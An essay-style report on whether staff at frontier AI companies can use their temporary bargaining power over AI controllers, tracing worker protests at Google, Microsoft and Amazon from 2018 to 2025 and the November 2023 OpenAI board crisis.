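# Employees of frontier AI companies as a temporary check on those who control advanced AI

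## What staff leverage is and what it might be used to secure

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable AI models. Their workforces are small relative to the influence of their products. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tetley (2026). Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Those totals cover every role, and fewer people, perhaps a few thousand across the industry, design, train and test the models.

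The companies currently cannot do without these employees, but they are trying to build AI systems that could do the same research, and OpenAI hopes to have one by 2028. The employees' leverage may therefore be temporary. They have already used it to contest military contracts and to bring back a dismissed chief executive. It is unclear whether they could also use it, before their employers stop needing them, to secure for people outside the companies a binding say over the values that advanced AI serves.

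Staff would bargain with the controllers, meaning the executives, directors, owners or officials who can decide what purposes an advanced AI system serves. Who they are varies by company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed ahead of its share sale, a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. Government officials can also be controllers if they can dictate terms to a company.

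Staff leverage is the power employees have over controllers because they can hurt the company by withholding work, leaving or speaking out. It comes mostly from scarcity. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 commentary, a venture capitalist recalled an AI technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The investor wrote that this number had since grown, but that very few people could push the frontier further. The investor also said that losing staff, which is rarely fatal to an ordinary software firm, could be fatal to an AI company. High pay is consistent with this scarcity. OpenAI's UK arm spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff in 2025, or about £2.3 million each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*).

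Revenue per employee is a weaker guide to staff leverage. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, put Anthropic's at $6.6 million a year, close to the chipmaker Nvidia's $7.2 million. But an average does not show what the company would lose if a particular person left, because it counts a researcher who can rescue a failing training run the same as a salesperson. A year earlier, Anthropic's figure was $1.4 million. The rise might mean each employee matters more, or that the company now needs fewer employees for each dollar it earns.

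### Exit, voice and outside options

The usual vocabulary for this kind of power comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Someone who objects to what an organisation is doing can leave (exit) or protest from within (voice). Hirschman defined voice as "any attempt at all to change" a bad situation rather than escape it (quoted in Heins 2020), so it includes trying to stir up public opinion as well as speaking privately to a manager. A person can exit alone, but voice takes time, invites reprisals and usually achieves little until others join in.

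How much either is worth depends on outside options, meaning what each party can fall back on if they reach no agreement. For a researcher, that is usually a job at a rival. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, is an extreme case. Shazeer left Google in 2021 to run the start-up Character.AI. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to get Shazeer back, along with key colleagues and the start-up's technology, and in June 2026 Shazeer left again, this time for OpenAI (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru*). The company's outside option is to have the work done by new recruits, a rival's staff or, increasingly, AI.

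Good outside options make employees' threats to leave believable, which gives their objections more weight. But Hirschman pointed out that when exit is easy, the members who care most about an organisation's quality tend to leave first, and they are the ones who would have protested hardest. An AI company whose most worried researchers keep leaving may end up with a quieter staff and no change of course. Leaving for a rival also does little to change what the industry as a whole builds, since the skill only moves from one frontier company to another, though it can hurt the company left behind. *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reported doubts in June about whether DeepMind could stay at the forefront, but its models had by then lost the top places on the leaderboards, and the departures may have been as much a result of that as a cause.

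### The means open to staff

Employees have a fairly standard set of ways to apply pressure, and the costs fall very differently.

| Means | Cost to the employee | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a task | A bad review, reassignment or dismissal, especially for someone acting alone | Delay, often slight if a colleague takes the work on |
| Open letter | Little time, but a name on record with the employer | Embarrassment, and second thoughts among recruits |
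| Walkout of a few hours or a day | Some pay and possible discipline | Publicity more than lost work |
| Strike | Pay for as long as it lasts, and the risk of replacement | Stalled research while fixed costs continue |
| Resignation | Salary, unvested shares and influence from within; much less if a rival pays as well | Lost expertise, which a competitor may gain |
| Disclosure to the press or a regulator | Dismissal or a lawsuit | Investigations, legal claims and lost trust |
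| Union | Months of organising and possible hostility from managers | A standing opponent that can bargain and call strikes |

Whistleblower protection makes it illegal to punish employees who report specified kinds of wrongdoing or danger, so it may not help someone who discloses a lawful project because they think it is wrong. A non-disparagement clause in a contract forbids a current or former employee to criticise the company, so it can prevent someone who resigns in protest from explaining why.

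Acts that carry little risk for staff are the easiest to ignore. Controllers who see a signature on a letter can reasonably guess that the signer may do nothing more. The November 2023 letter at OpenAI carried more weight because most of the staff threatened in it to resign. Staff can also look for ways to disrupt a company's work without being punished. *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, a May 2026 essay by Lovely, describes a "research strike", an idea from the union drive at Google DeepMind. Staff would hold back work likely to improve core products such as Gemini, but keep making minor updates to avoid detection. That would shield them from punishment, but an unnoticed slowdown puts no pressure on anyone until somebody announces it.

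An open strike by researchers might cost an AI company more than one would expect from its payroll, because the company would still be paying for research chips that sat idle. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and $3.2 billion on personnel, according to EconoTimes, and Fried notes that its computing contracts require minimum payments regardless of how much capacity it uses. Revenue would hold up for a while, though, because customers could keep using existing models. Staff influence is also limited because executives control the computing budgets, and the investor writing for Brookings doubted that any single employee could stop the release of a model that seemed too risky.

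### What staff might demand

Many staff demands concern a particular policy. The organisers at DeepMind, for instance, wanted Google to commit not to develop technology whose primary purpose is to injure people. If the company agrees to such a demand, staff get their way on that policy, but no one gains a say in later decisions.

Staff might instead ask for their own say in how the company is run. Brookings' commentary suggested an elected staff representative on the board, and works councils, which are formal bodies that let employees in some countries advise management. Anthropic has gone some way in this direction. Its employees, other than the co-founders, are to receive a special class of share that votes only on a limited set of matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the arrangement as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Long-Term Benefit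 Trust. If that reading is right, the employees' vote could matter a great deal, but only when they side with the founders, who are already among those in control.

The demand of most interest here is for an inclusive value process, which gives people outside the company a real say over the values an advanced AI system serves. Suppose a company must decide how its model should respond when a government asks for help identifying its critics. The company has an outside body choose 300 people at random from the countries where the model is used. They hear from experts and from people who could be at risk, deliberate for some weeks, and vote. The company has committed in advance to train the model on the rule they adopt. Without that commitment, the process would only be a consultation. OpenAI and Anthropic have both run experiments in public input, but neither handed over the decision.

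Some demands are hard to classify. The DeepMind organisers also sought an independent ethics oversight body, which could give a say to the public, to the staff or to nobody, depending on who appoints its members and whether Google would have to obey them. Staff have less obvious reason to ask for an inclusive value process than for anything else on the list, because it would give power to strangers, many of whom will not share the staff's views.

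### Whether the question can wait

The main argument for pressing for such a process now is that the public has to get its say while controllers still need other people's cooperation. Governments and companies have always depended on soldiers, clerks and engineers who could refuse to cooperate, but advanced AI could do much of their work. Lovely says that if researchers succeed in automating their own jobs, they will lose their leverage first and everyone else will lose theirs afterwards. Lovely also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who speculated in January 2026 that a system able to break into any computer could read the world's electronic communications and produce a complete list of a government's opponents. A group with tools like that could block any later attempt to revisit its choices.

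Others hold that value questions can safely wait, and perhaps should. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity first make itself safe from existential catastrophe and only then begin a "long reflection" on what to aim for. There are good reasons to wait. People disagree deeply about values, a rushed vote could lock in current prejudices, and advanced AI might itself help people think more clearly. Staff also have limited leverage, and they might do better to use it to keep AI under human control, since nobody's values will count for much if that fails.

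The disagreement is largely about who will hold power during the wait. Ord counts a permanent despotism among the catastrophes to avoid, so the plan to reflect later depends on nobody seizing control in the meantime. Waiting is therefore reasonable only for someone who expects power to stay dispersed. The objection also applies less to a demand for a procedure, which settles who decides but can leave the answers open to revision. It still partly applies, because choosing who gets a vote and how large a majority may bind the rest is a choice about values.

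The companies do not reject the principle. In its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*, OpenAI declared that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) "must be democratically governed". Such a declaration is easy to make, and it does not specify who would vote on what.

### Automation of AI research

The deadline for staff comes from the automation of AI research, in which AI systems take over the work of designing, training and testing new ones. In this work, a researcher repeatedly proposes a change to a model or its training, writes the code, runs an experiment on expensive chips, reads the result and decides what to try next. AI does not take over all these steps at once. OpenAI announced in the September post that it had reached the stage of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction,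 including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028. For now people set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system or pause it. AI systems also can't yet do reliably all the tasks they are able to do. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported in November that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own and failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

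Researchers' bargaining power depends on the replaceable share, the fraction of their work that AI could take over if they left. According to an argument published in 2025, their leverage shrinks as that share rises. Companies have a strong incentive to raise it. Mowshowitz considers AI that improves AI to be the core of Anthropic's business plan, and Lovely observes that full automation would let companies substitute chips for their most expensive and least replaceable workers.

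### Four tests

Four questions help compare the episodes in which staff have used their leverage, which differ in size, cause and country. Did the staff demand a policy, a say for themselves, or a say for others? How credible was their threat, given both their willingness to carry it out and the harm it would have done? What did the controllers concede that they would not have done anyway? Did the concession last?

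Lasting safeguards are difficult to secure because of what economists call a commitment problem. A promise is not believable if the people making it will have no reason to keep it once the other side loses its power. A durable safeguard is a rule or body that still constrains the people who control advanced AI after the staff who won it have lost their leverage.

DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014 was an early test of this kind of leverage, although the company's founders did the bargaining, not its employees. According to Lovely, they demanded that no military would ever use DeepMind's technology and that an independent ethics board would govern any artificial general intelligence it built. Their threat to walk away was credible because they had an offer from Facebook that would have paid them twice as much, which they turned down partly because Mark Zuckerberg would not accept such a board.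 Google agreed to both demands in the contract. The ethics board, whose members included Ord and Google's co-founder Larry Page, met once, in 2015. When the founders tried to break away in 2017, Google raised their pay and share awards and those of their staff, and they stayed. In early 2025 Google removed a section of its AI policy that ruled out applications likely to cause harm. After selling the company, the founders had no leverage comparable to their ability to refuse the sale.

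## 2018 to 2025: worker protests at Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Google adopted its AI policy in June 2018, after thousands of its employees objected to a military contract under the Pentagon's Project Maven, and cut it back in early 2025. Between those dates, workers at Google, Microsoft and Amazon tried many times to repeat the 2018 success, mostly by protesting against work for armies, police forces and immigration agencies. Managers made concessions fairly often up to 2020 and much less often afterwards. Most of the protesters were software engineers and other office staff. AI researchers are scarcer, so they may be able to achieve more than these protesters did.

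### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

Google won the Maven contract in September 2017, to supply software that would help analysts identify objects in drone footage. Because Google worked through a contractor, its role stayed hidden until Gizmodo and The Intercept reported on the project in March 2018. In a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, employees asked Google to cancel the project and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". They warned that the work would damage Google's ability to compete for talent (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018). They also argued that Microsoft's and Amazon's participation made the contract no less risky for Google, given its motto "Don't Be Evil" and its direct reach into billions of lives (Common Dreams,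 2018).

More than 4,000 people signed, according to Fortune (2018), or about one in twenty employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet. About a dozen resigned. The Intercept (2018) reported that over 700 academics had signed a supporting letter. Nine engineers in Google's cloud division may have mattered as much. They refused to build an "air gap", a physical separation between machines holding government data and all other machines, which Google needed to compete with Amazon and Microsoft for secret military work. According to *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022), the company did not want to alienate or work around such influential engineers.

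On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. The Intercept had found that executives expected the work to grow to $250 million a year, so Google was giving up more than the $9 million they had mentioned. A week later Pichai published AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue. These included weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

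The pledge was narrower than what staff had asked for. Google said it would keep working with the military in other areas, and software that labels objects in drone video is arguably not a weapon. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai did not specify how Google would answer for breaking the principles. No outside body could enforce the principles, and Google could delete them without anyone else's consent.

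Palantir, a data-analysis company that had built its business on military and intelligence customers, took over the work, and Maven continued. Google also withdrew in October 2018 from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles. But in December 2022 it accepted a share of the contract that replaced JEDI, and it now sells an air-gapped version of its cloud.

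Google removed the list of forbidden applications on 4 February 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) reported. In a post that day, *Responsible AI*, the company cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. Google had previously ruled out technologies whose purpose violated international law and human rights. It now promised only due diligence to "align with" them. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called this commitment almost meaningless.

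The pledge had lasted six years and eight months. It cost Google something, and the protest made the company wary of defence work for a time, according to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. But the staff had only won a delay at one company, and the military still got its software.

### Dragonfly, the walkout and the ethics council

In August 2018 The Intercept revealed that Google was building a censored search engine for China, called Project Dragonfly. About 1,400 employees signed a letter of protest, this time asking for a standing ethics review that included rank-and-file employees. In an email quoted in *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020), two organisers wrote that leaving individual employees to organise against each dubious project amounted to "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Google dropped Dragonfly, as an executive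 confirmed to a Senate committee in July 2019, but did not set up the review. Politicians, human-rights groups and Google's own privacy staff had also objected to the project, so it is hard to tell how much the letter contributed to the cancellation.

The largest protest of the period was about working conditions. On 1 November 2018 about 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out, after the New York Times reported that the company had given a $90 million exit package to Andy Rubin, the creator of Android, who had been accused of sexual misconduct. Their demands included an employee representative on the board and an end to forced arbitration, which required staff to take complaints to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Google made arbitration optional for harassment claims within about a week and stopped requiring it for other disputes with its own employees in 2019, but it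 did not grant the board seat. Contractors and temporary staff gained less, although the organisers had included them in the demands and, according to Logic, they made up more than half of the workforce.

Google can no longer withdraw its concession on harassment claims, because in 2022 Congress passed a law that lets people who allege sexual harassment or assault go to court even if they signed an arbitration agreement. The walkout was only one of many causes of the law, since the #MeToo movement was pressing for the same change across the whole economy. The weapons pledge was also a company policy that managers adopted under pressure, but it never became law and is no longer in force.

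Another protest, in spring 2019, bears more directly on whether staff would use their leverage to give outsiders a say. Google had appointed a council of outside advisers on AI ethics, including Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. According to *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024), more than 2,500 employees called for James's removal, citing a record of opposition to LGBT rights and immigration. Google dissolved the whole council little more than a week after announcing it. Google had picked the members and could ignore their advice, so the council was not an inclusive value process. The employees had not asked Google to scrap it, but they were using their leverage to decide which outsiders Google should listen to. A process that represented the public would include many people with views like James's.

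### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft's managers conceded much less. In mid-2018, when the Trump administration was separating migrant children from their parents at the border, about 500 employees signed a petition against the company's contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, replied that Microsoft was supplying email, calendar and document tools and that it had no part in the separations. Microsoft kept the contract. In October a group of employees published an anonymous letter asking the company not to bid for JEDI, the contract Google had just stopped pursuing. Microsoft bid anyway and won, though the Pentagon cancelled the award in 2021 after a long legal fight with Amazon.

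In February 2019 about 290 Microsoft employees objected to a $479 million contract to adapt HoloLens, the company's augmented-reality headset, for soldiers in combat. Nadella replied that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. The company stayed in the programme until 2025, when it handed the headset to the defence company Anduril after years of technical problems.

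One reason Microsoft refused when Google had given in may be that a smaller share of its employees protested. About 0.2% of Microsoft's roughly 130,000 employees supported the HoloLens letter, while roughly 5% of Alphabet's supported the Maven letter. Belfield, comparing Google with Palantir, also suggests that companies that depend on the public choosing their services have more to fear from bad publicity than those that sell to large clients. Microsoft sells a great deal to businesses and governments and had supplied the US military for decades, so a letter about military work was less embarrassing for it than for Google, whose motto was "Don't Be Evil".

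Amazon's staff had more success, but not on their own. In June 2018 around 500 of them asked the company to stop selling Rekognition, its face-recognition software, to the police. Amazon went on selling it for two years. It announced a one-year pause in police use in June 2020, during the mass protests over the murder of George Floyd, and extended the pause indefinitely in May 2021. Before the pause, according to Boag and colleagues, academic researchers had shown that commercial face-analysis systems made more errors on women and on people with dark skin. Civil-rights groups had campaigned against Rekognition since May 2018, and IBM had left the market the day before Amazon's announcement. The staff helped keep attention on the issue, but Amazon had been able to ignore them while they and a few campaigners were the only ones pressing it to stop.

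In the 2019 climate campaign, Amazon employees also used their position as shareholders. Many owned Amazon stock, and in April thousands publicly supported a resolution asking the board to report on its plans for climate change. It won about 30% of the vote. The employees then planned a walkout for 20 September. The day before it, Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, announced the Climate Pledge, a promise to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2040, ten years ahead of the Paris Agreement. Staff had wanted zero emissions by 2030 and an end to custom cloud services for oil and gas companies, which Amazon refused. The pledge still stands, but Amazon's reported emissions in 2024 were about a third higher than in 2019.

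### From concessions to dismissals

Google began to discipline organisers while it was still making concessions. Two leaders of the walkout, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, accused the company of retaliating against them in 2019, and both left that year. Google also hired IRI Consultants, a firm known for helping employers resist unions. In November 2019 it dismissed four employees who had been active in protests, saying they had broken its data-security rules. The employees said Google was punishing them for organising. A year later the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces US labour law, issued a complaint against Google over its treatment of several activists.

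The case of Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, most resembles the situation of today's AI researchers. In December 2020 Gebru was in dispute with managers over a paper that criticised large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said it had fired her. Nearly 2,700 employees signed a letter of protest, and her team asked Google to reinstate her in a more senior role. Google declined, and two months later it dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell. FAccT, an academic conference on the fairness of computer systems, then suspended Google's sponsorship. Gebru's expertise was scarce, but it lay in finding fault with the models, so her departure hurt Google less than losing someone who built them would have. The researchers most inclined to object to a company's course may often be the ones whose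 departure would harm it least.

Google dismissed far more people over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that it and Amazon signed with the Israeli government in 2021. Workers at both companies condemned the contract that October in an anonymous letter to the Guardian. In April 2024, during the war in Gaza, Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and California. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and about 50 in all, including some who said they had only been bystanders. It kept the contract, and Pichai told the remaining staff that the office was no place to debate politics.

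A similar campaign at Microsoft got a partial result in 2025. The company dismissed several employees for protests over its work for the Israeli military, including two who interrupted its fiftieth-anniversary event in April and others who joined a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith, in August. Also in August, the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. In September Microsoft cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services, though it kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. Smith credited the Guardian's reporting. Microsoft's terms of service already barred the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, so the reporters could show that a customer was breaking an existing rule, which managers find easier to act on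 than a demand for a new one.

In November 2025, a month after Amazon announced 14,000 job cuts, more than 1,000 of its employees signed an open letter against what they saw as the company's reckless rush to build AI. They gave their job titles but not their names. They asked Amazon to run its data centres on renewable energy and to keep its AI out of violence, surveillance and mass deportation. They also wanted working groups of non-managers to have a say in how Amazon used AI internally and in any layoffs that resulted. Like the signatories of the Dragonfly letter, they were asking for employees to have a share in the company's decisions.

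| Episode | Participants | Main demand | Company's response | Later fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Project Maven, 2018 | 4,000+ signatures, about 12 resignations | End the contract; never build warfare technology | Let the contract lapse; pledged not to build AI weapons | Palantir took the work; Google removed the pledge in February 2025 |
| Google: Dragonfly, 2018 | About 1,400 signatures | Ethics review with employee members | Dropped the project; created no such review | Project stayed dead |
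| Google: walkout, November 2018 | About 20,000 | End forced arbitration; board seat for staff | Ended forced arbitration for its own employees; no board seat | A 2022 law covers harassment and assault claims |
| Microsoft: immigration enforcement, 2018 | About 500 employees | Cancel the contract | Refused | Contract continued |
| Microsoft: HoloLens, 2019 | About 290 | Cancel the army contract | Refused | Anduril took over in 2025 |
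| Amazon: Rekognition, 2018–2021 | About 500 | Stop sales to police | Nothing for two years, then a pause | Pause made indefinite in 2021 |
| Amazon: climate, 2019 | Thousands | Zero emissions by 2030 | Promised net zero by 2040 | Emissions up by about a third by 2024 |
| Google: Timnit Gebru, 2020 | Nearly 2,700 employees | Accountability; reinstatement | Refused | Google dismissed Gebru's co-lead in 2021 |
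| Google: Project Nimbus, 2024 | Sit-ins at two sites | Drop the Israeli government contract | Dismissed about 50 people | Contract continued |
| Microsoft: Israeli military, 2025 | Small groups of protesters | End all such contracts | Dismissed several; cut off some services to one unit | Other contracts continued |
| Amazon: AI letter, November 2025 | 1,000+ | Limits on AI; a say for non-managers | No concession by the end of 2025 | |

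### What the studies found

In a 2020 paper, written when the protests still seemed to be working, Belfield tried to explain why. The paper reviews activism by AI researchers and technology workers from 2013 to 2019 and compares their situation with five conditions that economists had linked to strong bargaining power. Four of these favoured the workers. The companies' products needed constant upkeep and depended on public goodwill, the work needed rare skills, demand for those skills exceeded supply, and the workers were fairly committed to acting together. The fifth, the structure of bargaining, was unfavourable because few tech workers had a union and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. To show how scarce researchers were, Belfield quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who had advised them in 2019 to "vote with their feet" because there were not enough of them to go around.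 In 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the post that accompanied the removal of Google's weapons pledge.

Boag and colleagues objected that Belfield had relied on a handful of famous cases and had no convincing theory of why some campaigns succeed and others fail. That seems fair, because most of the five conditions also held at Microsoft, where the staff lost. Belfield also suggested that employees had something like a veto over military AI, because it could go ahead only if the government, the managers and the staff all agreed. But the government needed only one willing company, and Palantir was willing.

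Belfield foresaw some of what might weaken the staff, including a growing supply of graduates, a shift from research to more routine work, and a larger and less close-knit profession, but had only human replacements in mind.

Larger samples come from an archive of protests by technology workers. Tan and Nedzhvetskaya built it for *Collective Action In Tech* (2020) by searching news databases for words such as "petition" or "strike" near words such as "employee". They included only actions that involved at least two workers and an issue that mattered to people outside the company. By March 2023 the archive held 506 actions. In their later chapter on AI, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan examined roughly the first 300, from 2010 to 2020, and found 25 that involved AI, ten of which were protests against particular contracts.

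Most of the protests on their list were mild. Nineteen of the 25 included an open letter, and the only strikes were by food-delivery drivers in China. Boag and colleagues got a similar result when they coded 150 actions on ethical issues from the same archive, counting 73 letters and petitions and 11 protest strikes. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan found that AI workers justified their protests by arguing that they were suffering the harm themselves, that they ought to control what became of their work, or that they understood the system better than anyone else. Each is an argument for giving workers a say, and none of the 25 descriptions mentions a demand that the public should decide.

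Protest seems to have spread across the tech industry while declining at Google and Microsoft, two of the companies where it had been most visible. Anway, a law student who wrote about the archive for the blog OnLabor, reported that over 80% of the past decade's actions had occurred since 2019, with nearly 70 in 2021 alone. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, used 11,859 articles in US newspapers to identify 153 actions at Google and Microsoft, including lawsuits and resignations by individuals, and found that protest peaked in the late 2010s and has declined since. The two findings are compatible because the archive also covers warehouse staff, delivery drivers and many smaller companies.

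The subject of the protests changed too. Emily Mazo, who studies tech workers at Columbia University, told Tech Policy Press that from about 2014 to 2019 they organised mostly around issues outside the workplace. Pay and job security came later, and the earlier protests may have contributed to that change. Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) found in *Unlikely Organizers* that social activism at a company made labour activism there more likely six months to a year later. They explain that employees who protest together come to trust one another and fall out with their managers. Google fits this pattern, since the 2018 walkout helped to start the union drive at Alphabet, according to Fortune (2021). A failed protest may therefore leave employees better prepared for the next one.

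None of this research can show how often protest works. The archive contains only what journalists chose to report, mostly in English, and 58% of its actions took place at seven well-known American companies. It would not include a team that privately talked its manager out of a project, or a company that decided not to bid for a contract because of the Maven protests. Nobody counts the letters that drew few signatures and were forgotten, either. Even in the famous cases, the staff rarely acted alone. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* describes a study of corporate governance which concluded that workers and journalists had together changed Google's position on Maven, and that non-profits, investors and the 2020 street protests had all put pressure on the companies over face recognition. Isolating the employees' contribution would require similar cases in which everyone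 except the staff objected, and nobody has collected them.

### Why leverage weakened

The companies often gave up little in their best-known concessions. Boag and colleagues draw on the union organiser Jane McAlevey, who holds that the more an employer would lose by meeting a demand, the more power workers need to win it. Google lost little by ending forced arbitration. Maven was small when Google gave it up, although executives had hopes for it. The Nimbus and HoloLens contracts were large, and staff used much the same tactics against them. Part of the apparent decline may therefore come from workers asking for more.

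Google, Microsoft and Amazon all made large layoffs from late 2022 onwards, and workers who fear for their jobs are less likely to sign a protest letter. Redwine and Tan, in *Against Tech Oligarchy*, present the layoffs as part of a campaign by executives against dissent. Higher interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic probably explain more of the layoffs, though the effect on protest would be much the same whatever the cause. *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), a study based on interviews with 44 organisers in the United States, also found that unstable jobs and scattered teams made it harder to organise.

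Layoffs weaken some employees more than others. Since 2018, the few people who can train a frontier model have become more valuable, as their pay shows, while ordinary engineers have become easier to replace. The Maven protest included both groups. If the researchers now have to act without thousands of colleagues, they may still be able to hurt a company by leaving, but they will find it harder to claim to speak for the workforce.

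Companies also learned to make organising difficult. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Employees had used such channels to circulate letters. The dismissals of 2019 and 2024 showed that employees who went further than a letter might be fired. Google and others also began to sign contracts that they could not easily drop. Abdalla mentions clauses that prevent a company from cancelling because of pressure from workers, and Israeli officials said in 2021 that the terms of Nimbus ruled out a shutdown in response to a boycott. Such clauses bind the company in advance, so managers can truthfully tell staff who object that it is too late to pull out.

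Rival suppliers have made a company's refusal less effective and easier to argue against. When Microsoft cut off Unit 8200's storage, the unit reportedly planned to move its data to Amazon. By 2026, when staff again protested against Google's military work, OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms from the Pentagon. Google's managers could then say that refusing would lose the company business and change nothing on the battlefield. The Maven letter had tried to answer this argument by appealing to what was special about Google, which was easier before the company took on substantial defence work. Only an agreement across companies would fully answer the argument, and the staff of one company cannot bring that about.

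American law gives little protection to employees who protest about what their company sells or to whom. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together over their pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union, but it generally does not cover such protests. In Jefferson Standard (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes without connecting this to their pay dispute. Workers who lost their jobs over Nimbus have tried to gain the Act's protection by arguing that they were protesting about their working conditions as well as the contract.

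In April 2020, Amazon dismissed Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, two organisers of its employees' climate campaign, after they publicly criticised safety in its warehouses during the pandemic. The labour board's officials found the dismissals illegal, and Amazon settled in 2021 for an undisclosed sum. The two had been criticising the company's climate record for more than a year, but their legal case was strong because they had spoken up for warehouse workers.

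## November 2023: OpenAI staff bring back the chief executive

The protesters at Google, Microsoft and Amazon mostly wanted their managers to drop a contract, whereas OpenAI's staff wanted their chief executive back. The nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday in November 2023, and almost all the staff threatened to leave unless he returned. By the following Wednesday he was back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out had left the board. This is the most complete victory that employees of a frontier AI company have won, though they had powerful allies and asked for nothing that those allies opposed.

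### A board with no duty to investors

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit that would safely build AI "generally smarter than humans" for everyone's benefit. The computing this required cost far more than donors were likely to give, so OpenAI created a commercial arm, to which Microsoft eventually committed $13 billion. The nonprofit kept control. Its directors had a duty to the mission, not to investors, and Microsoft had no seat on the board. The directors could dismiss the chief executive if they lost confidence in him, and the bylaws let a majority remove a fellow director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

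Three directors left OpenAI's board in 2023, leaving six. Altman, Greg Brockman (the president, who chaired the board) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Any four directors made a majority. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

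Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo at the outside directors' request. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that the memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever sent it to the directors in a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. The secrecy may have made the dismissal possible, but it also meant that nobody had prepared the staff. Sutskever had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

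### From Friday to Wednesday

On Friday 17 November, at about noon in San Francisco, the directors fired Altman on a video call. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them, but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chair. He resigned from the company within hours, and three senior researchers then resigned too.

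*Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) summarizes press reports from the weekend. On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that Altman was fired over a "breakdown in communication", not malfeasance or safety. A group of investors was planning to join Microsoft in threatening lawsuits and withholding computing power. The directors agreed in principle to resign and bring Altman back, but wavered and missed a 5 p.m. deadline for averting a mass resignation. Staff were therefore already threatening to leave two days before their letter.

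On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to the office to negotiate, and Murati and other executives pressed the directors to reinstate both men and resign. That night the directors instead hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and the company promised to hire any colleagues who wanted to follow them.

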